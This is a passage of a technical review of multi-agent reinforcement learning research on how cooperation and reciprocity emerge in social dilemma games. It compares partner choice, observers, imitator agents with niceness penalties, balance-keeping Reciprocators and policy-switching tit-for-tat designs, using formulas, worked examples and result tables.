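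Two tit-for-tat agents that open with defection never start cooperating, so one agent has to cooperate despite its partner's first defection. An always-cooperate agent does this, but if it also follows out-for-tat, it leaves a tit-for-tat partner after round 2, just before that partner would have cooperated. The agents chose partly at random, so a tit-for-tat agent would sometimes cooperate after a defection, which could start a lasting partnership. Even so, a population of only strict tit-for-tat players would do badly in this setting.

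Defectors can also exploit unconditional cooperators easily if they can find them. Son and colleagues let their agents choose partners and, in some runs, told them whom they were playing. When agents saw only one past move, knowing identities reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. Defectors could pick out agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. With five or ten past moves visible, mutual cooperation rose above 50% and no longer differed significantly from the rate in runs without identities.

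No experiment with learned leaving has yet separated the two explanations. Leung and Turrini imposed out-for-tat and still got more than 80% cooperation, but their agents could also respond to a partner through their choice of move. A cleaner test would let agents learn when to leave while hiding the partner's last move from the policy that chooses between cooperating and defecting. If cooperation stayed near 75%, sorting and leaving would be enough to explain the cooperation. Forcing one agent in a settled pair to defect would also show whether its partner retaliates, leaves or carries on as before.

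### When direct experience was not enough

Russell and colleagues' agents cooperated using only their own experience of the current partner. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*. They returned to the design in which each agent picks a partner that cannot refuse, with 30 agents and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but each agent now remembered only the last move that each other agent had made against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%, and exploitation became the most common outcome. Cooperation rose above 40% when both the chooser and the chosen agent updated their rules for picking partners after each game.

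To fix this, they had one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both players' moves. Mutual cooperation then exceeded 90% from about episode 17,000, with tit-for-tat the most common strategy. In a population of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. Agents with observers chose about four different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 for those relying on their own experience. The observers restored a limited form of reputation, since they let agents act on what others had done to third parties.

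| Study | What an agent knows about a new partner | How partners change | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and Turrini | Its last move against anyone | Either partner can leave | About 85% |
| Russell and colleagues | Nothing | Either partner can leave | About 75% |
| Leung and colleagues, direct experience | Nothing | One agent picks, the other cannot refuse | Below 20%, or just over 40% if both update |
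| Leung and colleagues, one observer | Sometimes a move it has watched | One agent picks, the other cannot refuse | Over 90% |

The payoffs can't explain why direct experience was enough in one study but not in the other. Cooperation was rarer in Leung and colleagues' game, even though defecting on a cooperator gained only 1 point there, compared with 2 in Russell and colleagues' game.

The ability to leave a partner is a more likely explanation. In Leung and colleagues' game, a cooperator could avoid picking a defector but could not stop the defector from picking it. When agents relied on direct experience alone, at one stage an average of 18 different agents picked each always-cooperate agent per episode. In Russell and colleagues' game, a cooperator could have left each of them after one bad round.

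The agents also remembered different things. Russell and colleagues' agents had a separate policy for strangers, so they could defect on new partners and still cooperate with familiar ones, which put an agent that lost its partner at a disadvantage. Leung and colleagues' agents classed every partner, even one they had never met, as having last cooperated or last defected. Their records could also be many rounds old, and the other agent might have changed its strategy since. In Russell and colleagues' game, an agent's information about its partner always came from the round just played.

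Learning time may matter too. Most of Russell and colleagues' agents were still defecting at episode 17,000, when the populations with observers were already cooperating. The two studies used different algorithms, so their episodes are not directly comparable, but a population relying on direct experience may need much longer to start cooperating.

Direct experience therefore seems to be enough when agents can leave and can treat strangers differently, although no study has varied these features one at a time. *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) is the nearest evidence on being able to refuse a partner. Neighbours played only if both agreed, and cooperators came to cluster together. But the agents also learned from the average payoffs of the whole population, so they were not independent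 learners.

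## Can agents be made to reciprocate by imitating how others behave?

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed an agent's partners, information or options and tested whether it learned to reciprocate. Eccles and colleagues instead gave agents an extra reward for reciprocating. They trained two types of agent together. An innovator is an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator earns points from the game in the same way, but receives a penalty when it has recently treated others better or worse than the innovator has.

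The imitators' reciprocity is therefore built in. The experiments tested whether this would lead the innovator to cooperate without an extra reward for doing so. The innovator cooperated in all three games, though only partly in Coins.

### The penalty for a mismatch

Matching a co-player's degree of cooperation was not a new idea. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had an agent detect how cooperative its opponent was and choose among policies it had trained in advance, each cooperative to a different degree. An imitator has no such set of policies and learns to match while it plays. Its penalty is the squared gap between two niceness scores:

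$$r_{\text{int}} = -\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

Each score is a running total in which older actions count for less:

$$N_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lambda^{\,t-i}\, n_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the niceness of the action at step i, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. Eccles and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in every game and the separate discount factor γ to 0.99. If there are several imitators, each receives a penalty for its own gap with the innovator.

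In the simpler version, the researchers specified the niceness of each action by hand. The last two columns give the penalty weight c, which they tuned for each game.

| Game | Niceness of an action | c, hand-coded niceness | c, learned niceness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | −1 for taking the other player's coin | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Cleanup | 1 for removing waste | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harvest | 0 to 3 for eating an apple, depending on how many others are nearby | 3 | 0.1 |

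The Harvest score decays with each apple eaten, not with each time step. An agent that eats nothing scores 0, the same as one that eats only isolated apples, while one that keeps eating from dense patches approaches 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. The score therefore measures how carefully an agent chooses which apples to eat rather than how many it leaves.

The raw penalty could be much larger or smaller than the points at stake, so the researchers rescale it in each batch of experience:

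$$r = r_{\text{game}} + c\,\frac{r_{\text{int}}}{\operatorname{mean}\,|r_{\text{int}}|}$$

The formula in their paper divides the penalty by its plain mean, which is presumably a slip. The penalty is never positive, so its mean is negative, and dividing by it would turn the penalty into a bonus. With penalties of −1 and −3, the mean is −2 and the results are 0.5 and 1.5, so the imitator would get the largest bonus where it matched worst. Dividing by the mean absolute value, 2, gives −0.5 and −1.5, as intended.

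With this scaling, the penalty averages c points per step in every batch, however well the imitator matches, so the same gap brings a larger penalty as its matching improves. The penalty is also large compared with the game's rewards. In Coins, perfect cooperation would earn each agent about 25 points in a 500-step episode, while a penalty of 0.1 per step totals 50. The paper describes c as the penalty's share of total reward, which would make the penalty much smaller in Coins, but c is 3 in Harvest, and a share cannot exceed 1.

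### A worked example in Coins

With λ = 0.9, an innovator that took one of the imitator's coins three steps ago and takes another now has a score of −1 − 0.9³ = −1.729. An imitator that has taken none of the innovator's coins scores 0, so its penalty before scaling is 1.729² = 2.99. If the imitator also takes one of the innovator's coins now, its score falls to −1, the gap shrinks to 0.729, and the penalty drops to 0.53.

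The imitator with the clean record receives a penalty of 2.99 for being nicer than the innovator. Because the penalty squares the gap between their records, it would be the same if the records were swapped.

The imitator would gain from retaliating even without the penalty, because any coin earns 1 point. If it takes a coin from an innovator that has not defected, it opens a gap of 1 that closes only gradually, and the penalties add up to 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3. But taking a coin right after the innovator's two defections lowers the total penalty from 15.7 to 2.8. A selfish agent would take the coin in both cases, so the penalty mainly restrains the imitator when the innovator behaves well. The innovator then has something to lose by defecting, because it gains 1 point from each coin it takes but loses 2 for each coin the imitator takes in return.

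λ determines how quickly the imitator forgives. The table shows the imitator's unscaled penalty if it never retaliates and the innovator takes no more of its coins after the two in the example.

| λ | At once | 5 steps later | 10 steps later | 20 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.99 | 1.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 3.45 | 2.07 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 3.88 | 3.51 | 3.18 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

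With λ = 1, the penalty would stay at 4 until the imitator took coins in return. A lower λ lets the innovator make up for a defection by behaving well. But if λ is too low, the record fades before the imitator can reach a coin and retaliate.

### Learning what counts as nice

Writing a niceness score by hand requires knowing in advance which actions help and which harm. In their second version, Eccles and colleagues had the imitator learn this from its own rewards. A neural network, the niceness network, estimates two quantities. V(s) is the discounted return the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if the innovator then takes action a. The niceness of the action is the difference:

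$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

This is the advantage used in policy-gradient learning, except that the action is the innovator's and the return is the imitator's.

Suppose the innovator is standing next to one of the imitator's coins, and the imitator can expect 10 points if the innovator leaves the coin and 8 if the innovator takes it. If the innovator takes such coins half the time, V is 9, so taking the coin scores −1 and leaving it scores 1. If the innovator takes them nine times out of ten, V is 8.2, so taking the coin scores only −0.2 and leaving it scores 1.8. The score therefore depends on how the innovator usually behaves, and a habitual defector's defections score close to zero.

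The imitator still has an incentive to match such a defector, because the same network scores its own actions. If the imitator always left the coin in that situation, it would score 1.8 each time, while the innovator averages 0, and it would be penalised for the gap. To score itself, the imitator feeds its own states and actions into the network as if it were in the innovator's position. In Coins, the researchers swapped the coin colours in the innovator's observations so that the two viewpoints matched.

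These scores are unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, because the network has seen too little of their effects. The researchers therefore added a training cost that keeps the imitator's policy close to its estimate of the innovator's:

$$L = c_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{imitator}} \,\|\, \hat\pi_{\text{innovator}}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is large when the imitator favours an action that the innovator almost never takes. The weight $c_{\text{KL}}$ was 0.03 in Coins and 0.1 in the other two games.

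To check what the network had learned, the researchers ran 100 episodes of Coins with the final policies from one training run. On average, the network scored taking the other player's coin at −0.35, taking one's own coin at −0.004 and picking up nothing at 0.007, so it had clearly learned which action was harmful. The average penalty of 0.35 is smaller than the 2 points the imitator loses when the innovator takes its coin, because V already reflects the chance that this will happen. In one example, the network also scores the innovator's steps towards the coin as harmful, so it spreads the loss over several actions.

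### What happened in the three games

In Coins, both versions of the imitator raised the total payoff above that of two selfish agents, and players took a larger share of coins of their own colour. Cooperation stayed well below the near-perfect level that Lerer and Peysakhovich's planning-based agent reached. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the work, suggests that the imitators' reciprocity was not clear enough. A partner that adjusts its behaviour gradually gives a selfish learner a weaker signal than one that switches abruptly between cooperating and defecting.

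In Cleanup, one innovator trained with four imitators. The group cleaned far more waste and earned far more reward than five selfish agents, and its members shared the work fairly evenly. Imitators with learned niceness did almost as well as those with the hand-coded score, although they had to learn during training that cleaning helps others. When the innovator cleans and the four imitators join in, it gets many more apples than its own cleaning would have produced.

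In Harvest, Eccles and colleagues measured sustainability by how far into the episode the average apple was eaten. Perfectly even harvesting would score 0.5, and selfish agents scored about 0.1 because they stripped the apples early. Groups with imitators collapsed in the same way early in training but then recovered. Those with the hand-coded score recovered sooner and earned more. In a typical episode with learned niceness, the group still came close to stripping the apples. The researchers suggest that scarcity may help the imitators learn, because each agent's choices then affect the others more.

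These results show that groups cooperated more when they included imitators. The evidence that the imitators responded to the innovator within an episode is less direct and comes mostly from the edge norms discussed earlier. Eccles and colleagues did not report a probe test, such as playing trained imitators against one agent that always cleans and another that never does.

One experiment tested whether the innovator would keep cooperating without imitators. Several copies of an innovator that had trained with four imitators in Cleanup were put into one game, where they continued to learn. Cleaning and rewards quickly fell. The innovator had cooperated because the imitators made cooperating worthwhile, and had not become a reciprocator or acquired a lasting habit of helping.

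### Why copying a policy is not enough

The learned version has two parts that could produce cooperation: the niceness penalty and a similarity penalty that keeps the two policies close. Eccles and colleagues tested each alone in Cleanup. Groups with only the similarity penalty did no better than selfish agents, while groups with only the niceness penalty cooperated in some runs but not others. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to the policies drifting apart, which made the niceness scores unreliable.

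Copying a policy fails because the consequences of the innovator's actions reach it too late. Its learning algorithm credits an action only with rewards that arrive later in the same episode. Suppose the innovator stops cleaning for one episode. Imitators that match its recent niceness soon clean less too, so apples become scarce and the innovator's return for that episode falls. Imitators that copy its policy keep doing what it usually does and change only slightly after the episode ends, so the innovator gets a higher return in each episode by free-riding. Thousands of episodes later, nobody cleans and everyone is worse off, but the innovator's learning algorithm doesn't link this to its earlier choices.

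In evolutionary models, imitation has another meaning: players adopt the strategy of someone who earns more. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) points out that this requires players to share their strategies and payoffs. The imitators that Eccles and colleagues built do not need information about the innovator's payoffs, and they can match the innovator's kindness with quite different actions.

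### Keeping a balance instead of matching a score

The later studies described here did not rerun these experiments, but several changed one part of the design. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, replaced the squared gap with a running account of help given and received. Their agents, called Reciprocators, measure help as the change that an action makes to the other agent's expected return, compared with what the acting agent would usually do. The balance and the extra reward are

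$$B_t = B_{t-1} + \text{help received}_t - \text{help given}_t, \qquad r_t = B_{t-1} \times \text{help given}_t$$

Suppose the co-player has lowered a Reciprocator's expected return by 2, so the balance is −2. If the Reciprocator then lowers the co-player's expected return by 1, it earns an extra reward of (−2) × (−1) = 2 and the balance rises to −1. If it instead raises the co-player's expected return by 1, it loses 2 and the balance falls to −3. Neither helping nor harming the co-player earns extra reward when the balance is 0, so punishment can end there. Unlike a niceness score, the balance does not fade with time.

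In Coins, a selfish PPO learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to take a larger share of its own coins, and both agents scored above zero. In a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two selfish learners earned −1.98 each, while a Reciprocator and a selfish learner earned about −1.05 each.

Those prisoner's dilemma results came from agents that learned from exact average payoffs. When the agents learned from sampled play instead, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that the Reciprocator measured help against the selfish learner's usual behaviour, so once the learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation no longer counted as help. The extra reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner, until the damage the Reciprocator had done and the learner's growing defection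 brought the extra reward back. The learned niceness score could have the same problem, because it also treats habitual kindness as neutral.

The Reciprocator also needs more information than an imitator does, because it must observe its co-player's rewards. Its designers still have to set the weight of the extra reward by hand.

### Matching the group instead of a leader

The main experiments by Eccles and colleagues each had exactly one innovator. If every agent were an imitator, none would receive a penalty as long as they all behaved alike, even if none ever cleaned. Eccles and colleagues suggested training several imitators in parallel as a model of conformity.

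Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, did something similar in Cleanup, developing a model that McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had first presented in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. Each of five agents compares its recent cleaning c with the group average $\bar c$:

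$$r_{\text{int}} = -\alpha \max(\bar c - c,\, 0) - \beta \max(c - \bar c,\, 0)$$

The researchers drew α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent that falls 2 units short of the average loses 5.4 points, while one that exceeds it by 2 loses 0.36. If the penalty were the squared gap, as in Eccles and colleagues, both would lose 4 before scaling.

The penalty for cleaning too much can be this small because self-interest already discourages cleaning. If the others stop, the average falls, so an agent that also stops is no longer penalized for cleaning too little, and it has an incentive to collect apples instead. By the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the rewards from apples. The researchers interpret them as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning, rather than as a preference for helping.

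The researchers compared these agents with 120 people playing the same game. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable than when they were anonymous, and both shared the work by taking turns. Some loss of cooperation was to be expected in the agents' anonymous condition, because the researchers corrupted the information about contributions that each agent uses to calculate its penalty. Turn-taking is stronger evidence that the agents behave like people, because the penalty doesn't require it.

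Hughes and colleagues also argue that anonymity should not affect the imitators of Eccles and colleagues, because these agents respond to how nice others are and not to who they are. This seems doubtful, since an imitator in Cleanup has to match one particular agent, the innovator, and so needs to tell it apart from the other imitators, at least when they behave differently. Nobody has tested whether anonymity affects the imitators.

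Agents can also copy how others punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from public punishments which behaviour the group disapproves of, and are motivated to punish it. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), agents that behave alike in the game are pushed to reward and punish others in similar ways. Both methods spread a norm about how to respond to behaviour, which may support cooperation without any agent matching another's conduct.

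### How strict should an imitator be?

Eccles and colleagues used λ = 0.95 throughout, so their results do not show how much forgiveness matters. Two studies of selfish Q-learners mixed with fixed conditional cooperators give some idea. In both, 10,000 agents on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned 1 point, and defecting gained only 0.1 points.

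Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, mixed Q-learners with tit-for-tat players that each copied the last move of one randomly chosen neighbour. Q-learners on their own cooperated about 29% of the time, and copiers on their own stayed at their starting level of about 50%. In mixed populations with more than 80% copiers, almost everyone cooperated. The copiers passed on whatever they saw, and the learners had a reason to steer them towards cooperation.

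In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the fixed players cooperated only if enough of the five agents in their neighbourhood, including themselves, had cooperated in the previous round. Q-learners on their own cooperated about 47% of the time.

| Cooperators required | Overall cooperation as fixed players are added | Cooperation by the Q-learners |
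|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Rises | Falls below 47% |
| 2 | Rises | Rises at first, then falls |
| 3 | Peaks when about 30% of players are fixed, then falls | Rises at first, then falls |
| 4 | Falls | Falls |

The most lenient players raised overall cooperation only by cooperating themselves, and the learners exploited them. With a requirement of three, a minority of fixed players gave the learners a reason to cooperate. When there were too many fixed players, they were mostly surrounded by one another and set off mutual defection that the learners could not reverse. With a requirement of four, cooperation could hardly start. The game's payoffs also limited the effect of leniency. With a requirement of three, everyone defected once defecting gained more than about 0.18 points, whatever the mixture of players.

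### Unequal players and hidden information

The learned niceness score works only in symmetric games, where the imitator and innovator have the same actions, the same payoffs and comparable observations. Otherwise, the imitator cannot evaluate the game from the innovator's position. The imitator also needs access to the innovator's states and actions during training, which an independent learner would not normally have. Eccles and colleagues leave inferring these states and actions to future work.

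*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reversal of roles without adding to the reward. The agent predicts how its co-player will respond to an action, then estimates how well the co-player will do by swapping the two players' roles in its own value function. Adding this estimate to the agent's own value gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a punishing one. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and switches to the punishing one for a fixed number of steps when the co-player's actions have harmed it too much.

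In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave the pair 6 points and mutual defection gave them 2, two selfish PPO learners scored 2 in total. A PPO learner and the switching agent together scored 5.99, even when both learned at the same time. Cooperation depended on the switching, because when the agent always used its cooperative policy, the PPO learner exploited it and scored 3.7 to the agent's 0.7.

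The method also produced cooperation under unequal payoffs, as long as both players ranked the outcomes in the same order. But Morri and colleagues tested this only with two copies of the cooperative version, so they did not show that the method can reciprocate under unequal payoffs. In a small two-player version of Cleanup, a PPO learner paired with the switching agent earned a combined 16, compared with 18 when the agent always cooperated and 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are within the variation between runs. Punishment may help less in a game where the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

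An agent that uses its own rewards to estimate another's can be wrong when the two want different things. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) has each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees others do. When rewards differ, the model estimates what the agent itself would have earned in the other's position, not what the other earned. An agent may also forget rewards it no longer receives. For example, one that only cleans stops seeing the reward for eating apples, so the agents keep rehearsing past rewards. They use these estimates to pursue fairness or others' welfare, not to reciprocate, but an imitator that learned niceness in the same way would face both problems.

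Sometimes an agent cannot help the agent that helped it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) describes games where A can help only B, B only C, and so on around a circle. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails in these games because B can do nothing for A. The paper's agents keep a graph of who can help whom and who has been helping, and use it to direct help around the circle. They did better than selfish agents, although they often misjudged the graph.

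### Would the imitators reciprocate without the penalty?

An imitator is not a purely self-interested learner, because its designer rewards it for matching others' behavior. Methods without this reward tend to give up independence in another way. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) adds no reward for reciprocity, but each agent learns a model of the others' policies and calculates how its own actions will affect its reputation and later rewards.

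According to *The Imitation Game*, every agent in the groups with imitators, including the imitators themselves, did better than agents in purely selfish groups. But imitation isn't necessarily the best choice for an individual. In Cleanup, an imitator could eat apples while the innovator and the other three imitators clean, and without the penalty it would probably learn to do so. In two-player Coins, an imitator benefits from restraint only if the innovator retaliates, and the experiments provide no evidence that the innovator learned to retaliate.

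Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators, but they did not test whether trained imitators would keep reciprocating if they went on learning without the penalty. That test would show directly whether self-interest alone can sustain reciprocity once it is learned. Adding a second innovator would make the test harder, because it could free-ride on the first while the imitators followed the first.

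## How do other ways of building in reciprocity compare with imitation?

An imitator gradually becomes more selfish when its co-player does, so a selfish learner has only a weak reason to change. Other designs respond more sharply. Some agents switch between cooperating and defecting, some keep a tally of help and harm, and some calculate how their play will change what the co-player learns. Nearly all need more information than an independent learner has, and the designs with the most control over a selfish learner tend to exploit that learner.

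### Switching between two policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into their agent because training did not produce it. They gave policy-gradient learners one round of memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and started each game as if both players had just cooperated. The learners cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in every round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

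They call their agent, which switches between a cooperative and a selfish policy learned in advance, approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Recognising a defection is the hard part, because in Coins no single action is "defect", and two cooperative players may take different routes to the same coin. The agent therefore measures what its partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy:

$$D_t = Q_{\text{partner}}(s, a) - Q_{\text{partner}}(s, a^{C})$$

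Here $a$ is the partner's actual action and $a^{C}$ is the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. $Q_{\text{partner}}$ is the total reward the partner can expect if both players cooperate afterwards. To estimate the difference, the agent simulates many copies of the current game, starting half with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and compares the partner's average rewards. The difference is close to 0 if the partner took a different but equally quick route to its own coin, and about 1 if it took the agent's coin.

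The agent adds up these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for k steps, choosing k so that

$$V_{\text{partner}}(\text{cooperate now}) - V_{\text{partner}}(\text{defect for } k \text{ steps, then cooperate}) > \alpha \times \text{gain},$$

where α is a safety margin above 1. (The paper prints the two values in the opposite order, which would make the left side negative.) The punishment therefore grows with the temptation. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1.2. When R is 40, a defection gains 10 points and one round of mutual defection costs 15, so one round is enough. When R is 32, a defection gains 18 points and each round of punishment costs only 7, so the agent defects for four rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift, which always punishes for one round, cannot deter defection in that game.

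After k steps the agent cooperates again, whatever its partner did in the meantime, whereas tit-for-tat would wait for the partner to cooperate first. Returning to cooperation unconditionally makes it easy to restore mutual cooperation, but it also gives a constant defector a new chance to exploit the agent after every punishment. The table shows average scores from Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament in Coins. Their version of grim trigger responds to actions instead of gains, and defects permanently once its partner does anything that the cooperative policy would not have done.

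| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish partner | What a selfish partner earns | What a cooperative partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 109 | 68 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | −56 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 32 | 65 |
| Grim trigger, judging by actions | 2 | 2 | 3 | −56 |

An agent paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat earns about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. Two grim-trigger agents score no better than two selfish ones, because each soon mistakes a harmless difference in the other's route for a defection. Judging a partner by its gains avoids this mistake, and it matters more here than the choice of punishment.

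### Why switching did better than imitation in Coins

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat produced more cooperation in Coins than Eccles and colleagues' imitators did, probably in part because of its abrupt switch. It also calculates a punishment large enough to outweigh what the co-player gains by defecting, while an imitator only matches its co-player's behavior, which may not be enough to deter defection.

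But the comparison is unequal, and some of the difference may come from training done in advance. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns to cooperate before it meets its partner, by training on both players' rewards. In the experiment where a selfish agent learned to cooperate with it, its policies stayed fixed, so that agent faced a stable environment. Imitators have to learn how to collect coins, what counts as nice and how to match it, while the innovator is learning too.

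Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested the agent in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by gently hitting the ball back and forth. Two copies of the agent averaged −2 points each, compared with −7 for two selfish agents. The researchers could not repeat the teaching experiment in Pong. The threat of punishment matters only if the learner gives enough weight to later rewards, and their learning algorithm was unstable when it did.

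The method assumes that any two cooperative policies work well together and divide the rewards in the same way, so it fails when there are several good ways to cooperate. In Cleanup, two players might each expect to clean second. Each would then see the other gain by not cleaning and punish it, although both were willing to do their share. The agent also has only two levels of cooperation, whereas an imitator can respond in proportion to its partner's defection. A partner that defects slightly builds up its total slowly, but it eventually meets the same full withdrawal of cooperation as one that defects all the time.

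Without a simulator, the agent has to estimate its partner's gains with a learned value function. The function is least reliable after a player takes the other's coin, which is when it matters most, because cooperative policies never do this and so give it no examples to learn from. Small errors also add up, so overestimating the partner's gain by 0.01 per step adds 5 points over a 500-step game, as if the partner had taken five of the agent's coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a learned function to work in Coins by adding a second round of training that mixed in selfish and random moves, though it still did worse than simulation.

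Eccles and colleagues argue that a model of reciprocity should work with more than two players, should not need to observe others' rewards, and should learn during play instead of planning. Measuring the partner's gain also has a problem they do not mention. A partner that harms the agent without gaining anything adds nothing to the total, so the agent never responds.

### Learning both policies during play

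Some later methods still switch between policies but learn those policies from ordinary play. In 2020 Alexis Jacq and colleagues proposed a method that learns tit-for-tat behaviour in games with many states. According to Morri and colleagues, its agents need to see each other's actions and rewards. The method mostly prevents an ordinary learner from exploiting it, but it produces cooperation only when several players use it.

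Morri and colleagues' own method, reciprocal Q-augmentation, is the one that swaps the two players' roles in the agent's value function. In $Q(s, a_i, a_j)$, the agent's own action comes first and the co-player's second. If $\hat a_j(a_i)$ is the move it expects from the co-player when it plays $a_i$ itself, the two augmented value functions are

$$Q^{C}(s,a_i,a_j) = Q(s,a_i,a_j) + \alpha_C\, Q(s, \hat a_j(a_i), a_i)$$

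$$Q^{D}(s,a_i,a_j) = Q(s,a_i,a_j) - \alpha_D\, Q(s, \hat a_j(a_i), a_i)$$

The agent trains a cooperative policy on $Q^{C}$ and a punishing policy on $Q^{D}$. The table shows the results of both formulas for the prisoner's dilemma that Morri and colleagues used (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), with only immediate payoffs counted and both weights set to 1.

| Expected move by the co-player | Own payoff for C and D | $Q^{C}$ for C and D | $Q^{D}$ for C and D |
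|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| Defect | 0 and 1 | 4 and 2 | −4 and 0 |

With these weights, the cooperative policy cooperates even with a defector, which explains why a selfish learner could exploit it. For the punishing policy, defecting is worth 4 points more than cooperating, compared with 1 point more for a merely selfish agent, because the co-player's loss also counts as a benefit.

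The expected move comes from a model of the co-player. A recurrent network summarises both players' past actions in a few numbers, and a second network uses these to predict the co-player's move for each action the agent might take. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises abrupt changes in the summary. But both players move at the same time, so the co-player cannot respond to the agent's current action, and the second network can only learn which moves have tended to coincide. If the two players have cooperated during the same periods, the agent's cooperation may appear to cause the co-player's.

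To decide when to punish, the agent keeps a running score:

$$G_t = \max\{0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t\}, \qquad \delta_t = \sum_{a} \pi^{C}(a \mid s)\, Q^{C}(s, a_i, a) - Q^{C}(s, a_i, a_j)$$

The sum is the value the agent would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy $\pi^{C}$, and δ is how far the value of the co-player's actual move falls short of it. The estimate of the co-player's welfare inside $Q^{C}$ does not depend on that move, so it cancels. The test therefore measures the agent's own loss, whereas approximate Markov tit-for-tat measures the co-player's gain.

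Suppose the cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time and the agent has just cooperated. The agent's expected payoff is 2.7 points, so a defection by the co-player adds 2.7 to the score, and cooperation subtracts 0.3. With a threshold of 5, two defections in a row trigger punishment, but one defection followed by nine rounds of cooperation brings the score back to 0. Because the score never falls below 0, a co-player cannot build up a negative score to offset later defections. The designer sets the number of punishment steps in advance, so the punishment may not outweigh what the co-player gained by defecting.

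Morri and colleagues paired the agent with a selfish PPO learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and the player with the lower number gets a bonus at the other's expense. The table gives the two players' combined rewards.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with the cooperative policy alone | PPO with switching, policies trained in advance | PPO with switching, policies learned during play |
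|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The last column matters most because both players were learning at once, as in Eccles and colleagues' work. The results are very strong in the first two games. In the traveler's dilemma, the improvement from 14 to 16.8 is smaller than the variation between runs.

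In the small version of Cleanup, players can zap each other, which removes the target from play for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative versions trained together. Its PPO partner cleaned slightly more waste than a PPO learner paired with another PPO learner, but again the difference was within the variation between runs. The agent had learned to punish, but this did little to divide the cleaning between the two players.

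The agent is not strictly an independent learner. Its value function takes both players' actions as input, and both players see the full state of the game. The published formula for training its policy also averages over the co-player's true policy, which the paper says the agent cannot access. Presumably the agent uses its own predictions instead, but the paper does not say so. The method works only with two players.

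### Repaying influence instead of matching niceness

Zhou and colleagues built agents called Reciprocators, which keep a balance of help received and given. They start by measuring how an action affected a player, much as Eccles and colleagues' learned niceness does. A Reciprocator trains two estimates of the affected player's expected return. One uses the state and both players' actions. The other leaves out the acting player's action, so it reflects how the acting player usually behaves. The difference between the two estimates is the action's influence.

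The Reciprocator gives a reliable co-player little credit for cooperating but counts a defection heavily against it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, and counting only the current round, a Reciprocator that cooperates gets 40 if its co-player cooperates and 12 if its co-player defects. Against a co-player that cooperates half the time, the usual return is 26, so cooperation counts as +14 and defection as −14. Against one that cooperates 95% of the time, the usual return is 38.6, so cooperation counts as only +1.4 and defection as −26.6.

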